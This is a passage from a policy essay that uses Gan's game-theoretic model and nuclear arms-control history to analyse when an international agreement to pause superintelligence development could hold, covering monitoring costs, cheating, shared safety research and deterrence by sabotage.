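Monitoring also costs money. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that. If a unit of m costs each country 27, the countries will accept an m of at most 1.5 / 27 = 0.056. The response time must then be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months. It falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. The table gives the corresponding date under other assumptions, for a pause planned to last 36 months.

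| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |
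| The countries are equal, and cheating is decisive only after twelve months' worth of progress | 12.4 |

The dates mean little, because Gan chose illustrative values for the payoffs and the cost of monitoring. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since it depends only on computing power growing while the models stay the same. SALT I had a comparable weakness, because its limit on launchers mattered less as both sides added warheads to each missile.

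An AI agreement could avoid the problem by limiting chips as well as models. In Gan's equations, the response time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze on new chips would stop it shrinking. The freeze would also be very expensive, because companies use the same chips to serve customers.

Two features of the model make agreement look easier than it would be. First, Gan counts the cost of monitoring but leaves out the risk that inspectors may learn things that help their own side attack, which Coe and Vaynman thought most important. Second, if there is just enough monitoring to deter a rational government, 68% of attempts to cheat would still succeed. That may be tolerable when cheating gains a government a few missiles, but not when one successful attempt could be fatal to the other side.

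However, cheating may be less tempting than Gan assumes. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating benefits the follower only if it can do something decisive with its temporary lead.

The agreement lasts longer if both sides do the same safety research, because cooperation is then safer and worth more to each. Nuclear history suggests that this would take some trust. Jeffrey Ding's study of American help with nuclear safety in Russia and China, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing the more complex techniques required close technical cooperation, which could expose each side's secrets.

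### Is losing worse than the danger of hurrying?

The nuclear record provides the least evidence about the last premise. An atomic bomb did not endanger the country that built it until someone set it off, so a government could reasonably think it was safer with the bomb than without it. Superintelligence might endanger its makers as soon as it works. Soares told Yascha Mounk in an interview that the most likely result of building it is "literally everybody on the planet dying". If he is right, a country would be no better off winning the race than losing it to a rival.

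*Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives a cynic's explanation of why anyone would still race. The builders assume that someone else will build the technology if they don't, so they "might as well get rich before they die". This is the case in the worked game where the risk is 50% whatever anyone does and racing is the best choice. It assumes that no single builder's choice affects the risk, which is hard to believe when only a handful of companies are near the front.

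The closest nuclear parallel is the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill the winners too. Physicists could check that danger by calculation, but nobody has a similar calculation for superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues report that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years would be a reasonable number, but has also said he thinks the risk is more than 50%. A government could use figures from that range to justify either stopping or racing.

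Deterrence eventually let both superpowers keep their bombs without using them. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed a version for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that tries to gain dominance. This only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Brodie envisaged retaliation after an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage would have to come before the rival succeeded, based on a guess about what was happening inside its data centres. That is closer to preventive war, and a government that expected sabotage would have a reason to hide its project or strike first.

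Extreme fear can also make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan's agreement depends on the leader's threat to resume racing if the follower cheats. When Gan uses the simulation's 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and lose than start a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so the threat does not deter it, however good the monitoring is. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement can hold until the eleventh month. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is only slightly better than racing, so neither country will pay for the monitoring for long.
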